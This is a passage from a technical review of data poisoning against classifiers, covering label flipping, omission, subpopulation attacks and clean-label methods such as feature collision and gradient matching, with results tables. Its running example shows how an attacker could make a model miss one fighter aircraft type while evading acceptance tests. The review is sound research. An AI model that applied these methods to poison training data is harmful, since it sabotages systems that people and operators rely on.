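Withholding images gives a factor of 1 − η, compared with 1 − 2η for relabelling, so relabelling 150 images moves this boundary as far as withholding 300. Withholding also has no tipping point at one half. With 450 of the 500 images gone, the boundary between the victim type and the airliner is at 91%, so an ideal classifier would still correctly name an unmistakable photograph of the victim type.

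The formula probably understates the effect of omission. It assumes that the classifier has an exact model of the victim type's appearance, which a network can't learn from a handful of photographs. Giving every class equal weight in training would cancel the shift in the formula, but it would not replace the missing views of the aircraft.

Omission is harder to trace than relabelling. An auditor who checks all 50,000 images against their labels could find 150 mislabelled fighters, but if those images had been left out instead, the auditor would find nothing wrong with the rest. The only evidence would be a low count, which is normal for rare objects.

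### How the damage grows with the number of flips

Some of the more useful measurements come from an older experiment on federated learning, in which participants keep their data and train copies of a shared model on their own machines. A central server averages the results into a new shared model and sends it out for another round of training. The server never sees the data, so it can't check the labels.

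In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) divided a training set at random among 50 simulated participants, five of whom took part in each of 200 rounds. Malicious participants relabelled every image they had of one class. Because the division was random, the poisoning rate within that class roughly equals the share of participants who were malicious. In one experiment they relabelled dogs as cats in CIFAR-10, and in another they relabelled trousers as dresses in Fashion-MNIST, a ten-class set of clothing images.

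| Share of victim class relabelled | Share of whole set | Recall lost, dogs (points) | Recall lost, trousers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.4% | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 1% | 7.9 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 2% | 25.4 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 3% | 49.5 | 40.3 |
| 40% | 4% | 69.2 | 45.4 |

The trousers come closer to the predicted pattern, with almost no damage up to 20% relabelling and a large loss at 30%. Recall for dogs, which the clean model often confused with cats, fell more steadily and reached zero at 40%, before the theoretical tipping point. But similarity does not predict damage reliably. The clean model rarely mistook airplanes for birds, yet relabelling 10% of the airplanes as birds lowered their recall by 10.2 points, a larger drop than dogs had at the same percentage.

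When recall on dogs reached zero, overall accuracy had fallen only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs are a tenth of the test images, so their 69.2-point drop in recall alone would have lowered accuracy by 6.9 points. Gains in the other classes must have offset about 3 of those points. Most of that gain probably came from cats, which the model no longer mistook for dogs. In a separate set of results with 10% malicious participants, recall rose 3 points for cats, fell about 6 for dogs, and barely changed for the other eight classes.

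The curve applies less directly to ordinary training, because results in federated learning depend heavily on when the poisoning happens. When malicious participants took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model recovered. In another comparison, final recall on dogs was 57.5% if at least one malicious participant took part in the last round and 73.1% if none did. The losses in the table are averages over ten runs, so they combine results from models that had just received poisoned updates and models that had not.

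A high share of wrong labels can also have little effect. In Zhao and Lao's experiment, mislabelling about half of the truck images lowered recall by only 8 points. They started from a trained model and kept the learning rate low, so the wrong labels did little to undo its earlier training. Training from scratch on the same mixture of labels would probably lower recall more.

Recent work has added little to this curve. *GShield* (2025), on defending federated learning, assumes the same attack as Tolpegin and colleagues, in which each malicious machine relabels all its images of the victim class. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) varies the poisoning rate from 5% to 20% of the whole training set, without targeting a particular class. On handwritten digits, logistic regression, a simple linear model, lost 2.4 points of accuracy at 5% and 4.2 points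 at 10%, while a random forest lost about half a point at 5%. Average F1 fell about as much as accuracy, which suggests that the damage was spread over many classes.

Two other studies cover narrower cases. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) retrained the last layers of an eye-scan classifier after relabelling some scans of a minority disease, drusen, as healthy. Accuracy fell significantly, but drusen scans made up half of the retraining data, far more than a rare class would usually supply. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026) deals with models that generate images instead of classifying them. It derives that what the model learns to generate for the destination class moves toward the victim class in proportion to the contaminated share. A classifier's learned probabilities also shift in proportion,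 but its answers change only when one probability overtakes another, so a small drop in accuracy at 20% contamination gives little assurance that the drop will be small at 30%.

*The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) found that models appeared to perform well with up to 25% of the labels wrong when the training and validation data contained the same systematic errors.

### Trucks that sound like cars

Dahme's preprint on vehicle sounds reports a much larger effect from few flipped labels. It uses about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles in Melbourne traffic from the *MELAUDIS* collection (Parineh, 2024). Cars make up 84.4% of the clips and trucks 2.7%, or about 260. Dahme turned each clip into a spectrogram, an image of how loud each frequency is over time, and trained a small network to sort the spectrograms into six classes. He then relabelled 48 truck clips as cars, which is 0.5% of the data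 but about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks used for training. Over three training runs with different random seeds, the attack success rate averaged 95.7%, while overall accuracy stayed at the clean model's 87.6%.

Those two results are hard to reconcile. If the clean model recognised trucks well, misclassifying nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but Dahme's table shows no drop. Chance is unlikely to have hidden a drop of that size. His percentages fit a test set with 39 trucks, about 15% of all the trucks in the dataset, which implies some 1,440 test clips. By Jordan's formula, accuracy on a test set of that size should vary between runs with a standard deviation of at most 0.9 points.

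The simplest explanation is that the clean model already missed most trucks by labelling them as something other than cars, perhaps buses or trams. Dahme gives the clean model's attack success rate as approximately 0%, but that figure counts only trucks labelled as cars, so it is compatible with very low recall on trucks. Gains on other classes could also have offset the loss, as they partly did in the experiment on dogs and cats, but offsetting all of it would require the clean model to have mistaken about 3% of all cars for trucks. A third possibility is that the clean model already labelled many trucks as cars, in which case the 0% is wrong. Recall on trucks before the attack would largely settle the question, but Dahme does not report it.

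Other figures also suggest that the clean model was weak on trucks. A program that always answered "car" would score 84.4%, only 3.2 points below the trained network. By the formula above, relabelling 26% of trucks moves the boundary between trucks and cars from 50% to 68%, so a model that could tell the two apart should still have recognised the clearer trucks. Adding more poison barely changed the attack success rate, which was 94.9% with 96 flips and 95.7% with 192. Dahme takes this to mean that 48 flips were already fully effective and that fewer might be enough, but the rate would also stay flat if the flips had little to do with the failure. The 192-flip result is also doubtful because the training set had only about 182 trucks to relabel.

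Dahme also tried a backdoor version, adding a small bright square to the spectrograms of the relabelled trucks as a trigger. The model labelled 94.87% of test trucks as cars, both with the square and without it. He concludes that a trigger becomes redundant when the victim class is small, because the model has too few clean trucks left to learn from. Yet about 134 correctly labelled trucks remained, nearly as many as the roughly 150 bicycles the model would have had if he split every class the same way. The experiment can also hardly show whether the trigger works, because the model already misses 37 of 39 trucks without it.

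This is a preprint by a single author, who tested one small network and acknowledges that the small number of trucks may partly explain the high success rate. Its reference list also credits the recordings to someone other than Parineh. It is plausible that 48 wrong labels can erase a class of 182, but these results don't establish it.

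## Making a model miss a type of object that has no label of its own

Many classifiers use labels that are broader than the thing an attacker wants to hide. CIFAR-10 has a class for cars but none for green cars, which poisoning research often targets. *(A)iSpy* (2026), a paper on malicious code in machine-learning infrastructure, also includes green cars misclassified as birds. Suppose the developers of the aircraft classifier had used ten broad labels instead of 40 types. "Fighter" covers 2,000 of the 50,000 training images and 400 of the 10,000 test images. The type the attacker wants to hide makes up 5% of the class, or 100 training images and 20 test images. The confusion matrix has no row for this type, so nobody can measure its recall without first picking out those 20 images.

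Jagielski and colleagues designed their subpopulation attack for this situation. The attacker selects the group with a filter function and tries to raise error inside the group (target damage) while raising error outside it as little as possible (collateral damage). The fighter type is 0.2% of the test set, so even a complete failure on it lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.2 points if the other aircraft are unaffected.

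### Choosing a group and poisoning it

The attacker finds members of the group in a separate collection of similar images, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the developer's training data. Jagielski and colleagues choose the wrong label with the highest loss, which is the one a model rates least likely for these images. The poisoning rate, α, is the ratio of added images to the group's clean training images, so at α = 1 the group has as many wrong labels as correct ones. For the fighter type, α = 1 means 100 added images, about 0.2% of the whole training set.

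They define groups in two ways. The first, FeatureMatch, selects inputs by a known attribute, such as the age and race of the person in a photograph or the type of an aircraft. The attacker needs annotations of these attributes only for its own images.

The second, ClusterMatch, needs no annotations. The attacker trains a model, runs its images through the model and records the values that one inner layer computes for each image. Images that the network processes similarly have similar values, so a standard clustering algorithm can group them. A new image belongs to the group whose centre is closest to the image's values.

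Clusters from deeper layers were easier to attack. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, target damage to the five worst-hit clusters averaged 32.7 points when the clusters came from the last layer and 18.7 points when they came from the raw pixels. Clusters don't always match anything a person would name. One cluster of face photographs, for example, contained mostly older white men.

### What the attack achieved

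For the main image experiment, Jagielski and colleagues gave the developer 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and the attacker another 25,000. The developer retrained all layers of VGG-16, a network pretrained on ImageNet with about 134 million parameters. With α = 1, the error rate on the worst-hit of 100 clusters rose by 73.8 percentage points. According to the paper's introduction, the attacker added 126 images. The results list a size of 144, but this is an average over three poisoning rates, and the worst-hit cluster may differ between rates. Both numbers are between 0.5% and 0.6% of the training set.

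The table gives, in percentage points, the average target damage for the five worst-hit clusters in each experiment and the average collateral damage for the five worst-hit clusters at α = 1.

| Data and model | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, all layers retrained | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
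| Faces, VGG-16, last layer retrained | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 | 0.3 |
| Faces, VGG-16, all layers retrained | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| Film reviews, BERT, last layers retrained | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 | −0.3 |
| Film reviews, BERT, all layers retrained | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |
| Census records, small network | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 |

The face models predicted gender, the film review models predicted whether a review was positive, and the census model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. BERT is a pretrained language model.

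The collateral damage of 1.3 points caused more errors than the target damage of 61.6 points because it applied to far more images. The five worst-hit clusters for VGG-16 averaged about 180 training images, which corresponds to roughly 70 of the 10,000 test images. The attack therefore added about 45 errors inside the group and about 130 outside it. Overall accuracy fell by about 1.7 points, mostly because of errors that the attacker did not want. Some of the collateral damage may be ordinary variation between training runs. The figure for film reviews was negative, meaning that accuracy outside the group rose slightly, and the poison is very unlikely to have caused that rise.

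Choosing the worst clusters after the test also inflates the measured target damage. A cluster with 120 training images has only about 48 test images. By Jordan's formula, the difference in error between two clean runs on so few images could have a standard deviation of up to 8 points for the small network. At that upper limit, the five worst of 100 clusters would average about 16 points of apparent damage without any poison. Chance could therefore explain much of the 16.3 points in the first row, but not 61.6 points.

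The results for text were much weaker. With only BERT's last layers retrained, no cluster lost as much as 5 points until α reached 2, when the worst-affected cluster lost 20.3. With all layers retrained, the worst lost 20.4 points at α = 1 and 50.6 at α = 2. Because training took so long, these experiments covered only a sample of the clusters and may have missed some of the most vulnerable ones.

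Damage on CIFAR-10 also fell when the attacker didn't know which network the developer used. Jagielski and colleagues used ResNet-50 to find the clusters, then attacked VGG-16. Accuracy on the five worst-hit clusters fell by about 16 points instead of 62. Using four times as much poison made almost no difference, and the worst cluster lost barely more accuracy than the average of the worst ten. Such uniform results are odd for clusters with about 50 test images each, and the researchers do not explain them.

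An attacker who wants to hide a particular aircraft cannot choose the most vulnerable cluster, so the results for groups defined by attributes are probably a better guide to how well the attack would work. On the census data at α = 1, the five worst-hit attribute groups lost 21.0 points of accuracy on average, compared with 34.3 for clusters. Accuracy for one of them, Black women with a high school education, fell from 91.4% to 76.7% at α = 2.

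Altering pixels as well as labels helped only against simple models. On a sample of ten groups of faces, with only the last layer retrained, wrong labels alone caused an average of 8.4 points of damage at α = 1. Adjusting the pixels as well raised this to 38.6 points, but each attack took more than five hours. When the developer retrained all layers, a faster version of the pixel adjustment did less damage than wrong labels alone.

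### Why a distinct group can fail alone

The poison contains only wrong labels for one group, so the damage outside it depends on whether the model can distinguish that group from everything else. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, express this with the law of total probability. For an image x, a label y and groups a, the training data gives

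$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_a P(y\mid x,a)\,P(a\mid x)$$

The first factor is the mix of labels that such an image would have in group a, and the second is the probability that the image belongs to that group. If the fighter type has a distinctive shape, the second factor is close to 1 for that type and close to 0 for the others. The model can then learn the type's labels, half of which are wrong, separately from the correct labels of other fighters. If the photographs are too coarse to tell fighter types apart, the 100 wrong labels mix with 2,000 correct ones. Fewer than 5% of the fighter labels are then wrong, so the model still recognises clear photographs of all fighters.

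Jones and colleagues tested this on eleven combinations of a medical image collection and a patient attribute, such as chest X-rays and sex. In each, they relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. To measure how distinct the groups were, they trained a classifier to recognise the group and calculated its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUCs ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Below 0.9, they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as AUC rose, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

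Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, give a clearer contrast. They trained models to separate dense from less dense breast tissue in X-rays from three makes of scanner. A network could tell the makes apart perfectly, and Fujifilm scanners produced 2.7% of the images. They changed the label to "not dense" for 30% of the Fujifilm patients in the lower of two "dense" categories. Recall on dense tissue fell from 92.3% to 75.0% for Fujifilm images, but by less than a point for the other two makes. They then made the same change in a random third of all the images, which a network could not distinguish from the rest, and recall in that third fell only from 91.6% to 91.0%.

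The Fujifilm result also shows that a model can lose much of its recall on a group even when most of the group's labels are correct. The model gave every Fujifilm image a lower score for dense tissue, but all three makes shared one threshold, which was largely determined by the scanner with 89% of the images. False alarms on Fujifilm images also fell, from 6.9% to 1.3%. Recall also depended on the labels used to set the threshold. When Stanley and colleagues mislabelled the majority scanner's images instead, recall on those images was 89.8% with a threshold set on clean labels and 51.8% with one set on labels containing the same errors.

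Damage to one group can spread to others that look similar. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) relabelled pneumonia patients as healthy in chest X-rays, one sex or age group at a time. The models missed more pneumonia in the attacked group, but attacking patients aged 60 to 80 also harmed those aged 40 to 60. The damage mostly carried over to X-rays from two other collections. Kulkarni and colleagues detected it by counting misses in each group, which any tester with the patients' ages and sexes could do. They still call the attack undetectable because overall performance hardly changes.

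Poisoning aimed at one group is more likely to affect others when the model is simple. In experiments on census data in *Multigroup Robustness* (2024), changing the labels of one demographic group significantly affected other groups only when the model was logistic regression. Removing the information that identifies a group can make the group harder to target. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) describes a lung-cancer model that used image summaries stripped of demographic information. With this model, flipping the labels of one sex barely widened the gap in errors between the sexes. This defence would be harder to apply to aircraft, because the shape that identifies a type of fighter also helps to identify it as a fighter.

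### Why some groups are easier to attack

Jagielski and colleagues found that poisoned models lost most of their accuracy on some groups but little on others. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, investigated why, using linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. They generated 1,430 artificial datasets with only two features, so that they could plot every attack. For 12,317 groups, they measured how much poison, as a share of the whole clean training set, it took to make the model misclassify half of the group. Their attacks chose the features of the poison as well as its labels.

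When the two classes overlapped heavily, most groups were easy to attack. In one such dataset, the hardest group required poison equal to only 3.5% of the training set. When the classes were well separated, the amount of poison required varied much more between groups, from about 5% to 36% of the training set within a single dataset.

The best predictor was a difference in loss. Let L(h) be the loss of a model h on the clean training data, and G the group under attack. Then

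$$\text{gap}(G)=\min_{h\ \text{misses at least half of}\ G} L(h)\;-\;L(h_{clean})$$

The gap is how much worse a model must fit the clean data to miss at least half of the group. A group at the edge of its class has a small gap, because the boundary can shift to cut it off without affecting many other examples. A group in the middle of its class has a large gap, because a straight boundary cannot cut it off without also misclassifying its neighbours. Those neighbours have correct labels, so the attacker needs enough poison to outweigh them.

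Rose and colleagues found no strong correlation between how hard a group was to attack and its size, or the clean model's accuracy or loss on it. The same pattern appeared in 2,736 groups from the census data. Two groups of women in clerical jobs were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly, but the group listed as "not in family" required poison equal to 7% of the training set, while the group listed as "unmarried" required 2%. Two fighter types with equal numbers of images and equal recall could likewise differ severalfold in how much poison it takes to hide them, and ordinary test results would not reveal the difference.

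A defender could estimate the gap by training a model to miss a given type and checking how well it fits everything else. But these results come only from linear models. A neural network's decision boundary can bend around a group in the middle of its class, so the gap may be small for many more groups.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, attacked 100 individual photographs of airplanes in CIFAR-10, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the other nine classes. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average. Of the 900 combinations of image and target class, 59% succeeded in every trial and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials. Images that clean models classified correctly throughout training were the hardest to attack. That seems to conflict with what Rose and colleagues found, but the two studies used different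 kinds of model and attack, and a single image has no other members of its group to be misclassified along with it. A predictor that works for single images may not work for a whole type of aircraft.

### Larger models

Larger models should also be easier to attack because their boundaries can be more flexible. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 1,626 poisoning experiments, using models of several sizes on census records, internet comments and photographs of celebrities. The researchers changed the labels of existing examples instead of adding new ones, so at α = 2 two-thirds of the group had wrong labels.

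| Data | Extra target damage in the largest model, α = 1 | Extra target damage in the largest model, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Census records | 82% | 89% |
| Internet comments | 27% | 45% |
| Celebrity photographs | 0% | 22% |

The percentages compare the largest model with the smallest. An 89% increase would raise target damage from 20 points to about 38. An example with artificial data shows the likely mechanism. The same attack hardly moved the boundary of a logistic regression model, because correctly labelled groups nearby held it in place, but a network with two layers of 300 units bent its boundary around the poisoned group.

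Model size mattered mainly for medium-sized groups. One such group was 314 non-toxic comments that mentioned Buddhists. At α = 2, its target damage was 2 points in the smallest language model, "tiny", and 82 points in "medium", which is three sizes larger in the same family. Every model learned to misclassify large groups, and the smallest groups were barely affected in any model, with average damage of 4 points for comments and 9 for photographs.

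That last finding appears to conflict with the CIFAR-10 results, where the model failed badly on clusters of fewer than 200 images. The choice of groups probably explains much of the difference. Jagielski and colleagues reported results for the worst of 100 clusters that a network already treated as distinct. Gupta and colleagues used combinations of attributes, such as older people with blond hair, pale skin and no beard, and separating such groups does little to help a network predict gender. Their groups were also a smaller share of the data, and the smallest had only 226 of the 162,770 photographs. A rare fighter type resembles the CIFAR-10 clusters because its shape is distinctive, but it resembles Gupta and colleagues' groups because it is rare, so neither study settles how vulnerable it would be.

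The comparison by size also has limits. The largest image model had 45 million parameters and did no worse than the smallest at α = 1. For the same VGG-16 network on faces, Jagielski and colleagues reported damage of 13.2 points with only the last layer retrained and 38.5 points with all layers retrained, which suggests that the number of retrained parameters matters as well as network size. Retraining only the last layer may therefore limit the damage, although the network retrained that way also had lower clean accuracy (84.6% compared with 96.3%).

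### Whether an algorithm can prevent it

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learning methods cannot resist these attacks. They assume that the data consists of k groups that do not overlap, and that there are two classes. The learner gives each group a single label, the one that most of its training examples have, and ignores the labels in all other groups. They call such a learner locally dependent. For any dataset D of n examples, there is then a poison P with

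$$|P|\le \frac{n}{k}\quad\text{and}\quad \Pr\big[A(D\cup P)=A(D)\big]<\tfrac12$$

So an attacker can probably change the model by adding at most n/k examples. The smallest of the k groups has at most n/k examples, and the attacker adds a copy of each with the opposite label. That group then has equal numbers of both labels, and the learner cannot distinguish the genuine half from the copies. If the aircraft data consisted of 500 such groups, 100 images would be enough to attack the smallest.

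A second part of the theorem shows that fewer poisoned examples are enough when the groups are unequal. Suppose there are 1,000 examples in five groups, and the rarest group has a 1% chance of supplying each example. The first bound allows for 200 poisoned examples, while under the second, 20 are enough with a probability of 99.3%. The printed proof uses a slightly stronger inequality than the standard one. The standard inequality would give 96%, but a direct calculation for this case gives more than 99%. Gupta and colleagues extend the result from the smallest group to any group.

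The theorem assumes that the learner decides group by group. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training examples, are among the methods known to do this. Some experiments support the conjecture that neural networks do too.

Jagielski and colleagues say practice may differ because a real model may not decide group by group, and because some groups were hard to attack in their experiments. No group fell to 0% accuracy even at α = 2, when wrong labels outnumbered correct ones two to one. A locally dependent learner would have misclassified every member of the attacked group.

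Their other reason is that the theorem covers only automatic defences. A person who looks at the 100 added photographs can see that they show fighters, which the labels alone do not show. Automatic filters had mixed results against these attacks, and they can discard honest examples of rare groups. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that removing such examples along with the poison lowered a measure of performance on minority groups from 55% to 41%. For the same reason, *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends checking a filter's false alarms within each harmless subgroup.

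### What a test of the whole class can detect

Human checking could also mean a trusted test set with finer annotations than the model's own labels, as Jagielski and colleagues suggest. In the fighter example, the clean model recognises 360 of the 400 fighters in the test set, including 18 of the 20 images of the victim type. After a complete failure on that type, the model recognises 342, and recall on "fighter" falls from 90% to 85.5%. With the finer annotations, a tester could also measure recall on the victim type alone, which falls from 90% to zero.

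By the usual approximation, the buyer needs about 310 fighter images for an 80% chance of detecting that fall with a 5% false-alarm rate. The buyer has 400, which raises the chance to about 86%. But if the buyer tests all ten classes and tightens the rule to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the chance drops to about 58%. A partial failure is harder to detect. If the type lost 74 points of recall, like the worst-hit CIFAR-10 cluster, recall on all fighters would fall only to 86.3%, and the buyer would need about 450 images to detect that as reliably.

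These figures assume that the buyer requires 90% recall on fighters. If the contract requires 85%, the model passes even if it misses every fighter of the targeted type. If the test set recorded the aircraft type in each image, the buyer would see that the model missed all 20 images of that type, where a sound model would miss about two. But an attacker could choose a distinction that nobody recorded, such as one variant of the aircraft or one way of carrying external fuel tanks.

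## Poisoned examples whose labels are correct

An auditor can find most of the poison described so far by comparing training images with their labels. Clean-label poison passes that check because every label is correct. For example, an attacker who wants one photograph of a fighter jet classified as an airliner makes small changes to training photographs of airliners, which keep the label "airliner". The attacker doesn't change the fighter images, so an auditor who looked only at those would find nothing wrong.

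The best-known clean-label attacks target a single photograph that the attacker already has, called the victim image. To hide a type of aircraft, an attacker must fool the model on photographs not yet taken, and experiments so far suggest that clean-label poison is much less effective at this.

### Feature collision

An image's features are the values that a network computes for it in the second-to-last layer. The last layer separates the classes using only these values, so two images with nearly the same features get the same answer, even if they look quite different to a person.

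Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, use this to build a poison. They start with a victim image t and an ordinary image b from the destination class, and search for an image p that solves

$$p=\arg\min_x\;\|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

Here f(x) is the list of features for image x. The first term is small when the poison's features match the victim's. The second is small when the poison's pixels match those of b, so that a person still labels it as an airliner. β sets the weight of the second term.

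A clean model would put this poison in the victim's class because it has the victim's features. Training on it with the label "airliner" shifts the boundary until the poison is on the airliner side, and the victim image, which lies right beside it, usually ends up there too. The victim image isn't in the training set, so its correct label can't counteract the shift. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes a variant in which several poisons surround the victim.

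Shafahi and colleagues tested the method on a pretrained network, retraining only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. They targeted 1,099 test images one at a time, using a single poisoned training image for each, and every attack succeeded. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points from 99.5%. But success was nearly guaranteed because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image perfectly, including the poison. With 50,000 training images, it would no longer be certain to do so.

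A single poison failed when they retrained all the layers. The network adjusted its early layers until the poison's features resembled those of other images in its class, while the victim's features stayed where they were. To prevent this separation, they made 50 poisons from different images and blended a copy of the victim, at 30% opacity, into each. About 60% of attacks then made the network classify a chosen CIFAR-10 bird as a dog. Attacks meant to get airplanes classified as frogs succeeded on 53% of random airplanes and on 70% of the 50 that the clean model recognised with the least confidence.

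The attacker also has to know the features the developer's network will compute. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) deals with this by matching the victim's features in several networks at once. A network trained from random parameters is harder to attack because its features don't exist until training has begun.

### Looking a few training steps ahead

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, return to the two-level problem that Zhao and Lao avoided. In slightly trimmed notation, it is

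$$\min_{X_p}\;L_{adv}\big(x_t,y_{adv};\theta^*(X_p)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*(X_p)=\arg\min_\theta L_{train}\big(X_c\cup X_p,\,Y;\theta\big)$$

$X_p$ are the poison images, $X_c$ are the clean ones, and Y are the labels, which are all correct. The developer fits θ* to the poison and clean images together, as in Zhao and Lao's version, but here the attacker wants a low loss on a single victim image $x_t$ with the destination label $y_{adv}$.

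Instead of a full training run for every small change to a pixel, Huang and colleagues run only two training steps and then ask how the pixels should change:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{train}(\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{train}(\theta_1)$$

$$X_p\leftarrow X_p-\gamma\,\nabla_{X_p}L_{adv}(x_t,y_{adv};\theta_2)$$

The learning rate is α, and γ sets the size of each change to the poison. The attacker repeats the calculation on 24 networks at different stages of training, restarting each from new random parameters once it has trained long enough. A poison tuned to one network at one stage would probably fail on the developer's network, which starts from random parameters the attacker cannot know.

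This was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch. When 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set was poison (500 images), between 40% and 90% of attacks succeeded, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Feature collision never succeeded in the same setting. In a test on a pretrained network, the successful poisons also weren't close to the victim in feature space, so a defender who searches for collisions could miss them.

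The same method can work by poisoning images from the victim's own class. Huang and colleagues altered photographs of birds so that a model would misclassify one chosen bird image as any other class, and all 20 models they trained did so. The same attack on an airplane image succeeded 95% of the time. The attacks altered every CIFAR-10 training image of the victim's class, which is 10% of the training set. A sole supplier of photographs of one aircraft type could control all the training images of that type, but each test measured the effect on only one image.

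### Gradient matching

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a cheaper route that needs only one trained network and no steps ahead. If g is the gradient of the training loss, the effect of a small training step of size η on the attacker's loss is approximately

$$L_{adv}(\theta-\eta g)\approx L_{adv}(\theta)-\eta\,\langle\nabla L_{adv}(\theta),\,g\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when two gradients point in broadly the same direction. In that case, each step that improves the developer's model on its training data also moves it closer to misclassifying the victim.

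The easiest way to get such a gradient would be to add the victim image with the wrong label. An attacker who can't do that can alter correctly labelled images until they push the parameters in nearly the same direction. Geiping and colleagues minimise

$$B(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\big\langle\nabla_\theta L(F(x^t,\theta),y^{adv}),\;\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta L(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i)\big\rangle}{\big\|\nabla_\theta L(F(x^t,\theta),y^{adv})\big\|\;\big\|\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta L(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i)\big\|}$$

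F is the network. The first gradient in the numerator is the one that training on the mislabelled victim $x^t$ would produce. The second is the sum of the gradients from P poisons, each an image $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$ and a small change $\Delta_i$ to its pixels. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two, so B is zero when they point the same way. Dividing by the gradients' lengths leaves only their directions to match, because their sizes vary too much during training. Each pixel value, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, can change by at most ε.

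Geiping and colleagues prove that the attacker's loss falls at every step if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. But the attacker aligns them for only one set of parameters, and the developer's network passes through many others. In a network the researchers trained on poisoned data, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training, while it turned negative in a network trained on clean data.

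The poison also has to still work after the random shifts, crops and flips that many developers apply to training images. When Geiping and colleagues ignored these changes while making the poison, only 33% of attacks succeeded against a developer who used them. Applying similar changes while making the poison raised the success rate to 91%.

They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, again with 1% of the training set poisoned.

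| Method | Success, six-layer network | Success, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 53% | 1% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 43% |
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only ten victim images, and the standard errors reach 13 points. Most of the six-layer results also allowed pixel changes of up to 32, a generous limit. In a benchmark of 100 victims that limited pixel changes to 8, gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18. The same poison succeeded 8% of the time on VGG11, a different kind of network. Including VGG11 among the networks used to make the poison raised this to 35%.

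The attack also worked on ImageNet. With a limit of 8, it succeeded 80% of the time against ResNet-18 when 0.05% of the training images were poison. All the poison comes from the destination class, and each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes holds about 0.1% of the images, so the attacker altered about half of the class. If the aircraft collection had 1,250 airliners, poisoning 1% of its 50,000 images would mean altering 500 airliners, or 40% of them. A common destination class helps the attacker here too, because the changes affect a smaller share of it.

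The attack can work even if the developer collects only some of the poisons. When Geiping and colleagues discarded a random half of the poisoned ImageNet data before training, all five attacks still succeeded, and when they discarded 70%, three of the five did. The attack succeeded less often when they uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service whose users can't see the model. Even with a pixel limit of 32, the destination class was the top answer in only one of five runs.

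### From one image to a whole class

In experiments on CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues found that poison for one victim image lowered overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. They also built poison that targeted several victim images at once, all drawn at random from one class.

| Victim images | Poison, share of training set | Average success | Victim images misclassified, on average |
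|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1% | 36% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4% | 65% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 4% | 26% | 2.0 |
| 16 | 4% | 18% | 2.9 |

In the last row, the attacker altered 2,000 images, 40% of the destination class, to get about three photographs misclassified. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each class.

Similar victims should be easier to attack together, because their gradients point in similar directions and the same poison can work on several of them. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with their clusters by running gradient matching with 500 poisons against 30 victims at a time. They chose the victims either at random from one class or from a single cluster within a class, and repeated each version 24 times. On average, the model misclassified 7.2% of the random victims and 13.4% of those from one cluster. The most effective attack reached 30% on random victims and 95% on a cluster.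 The 95% attack accounts for much of the difference in averages, which are 6.2% and 9.8% without the best attack in each group.

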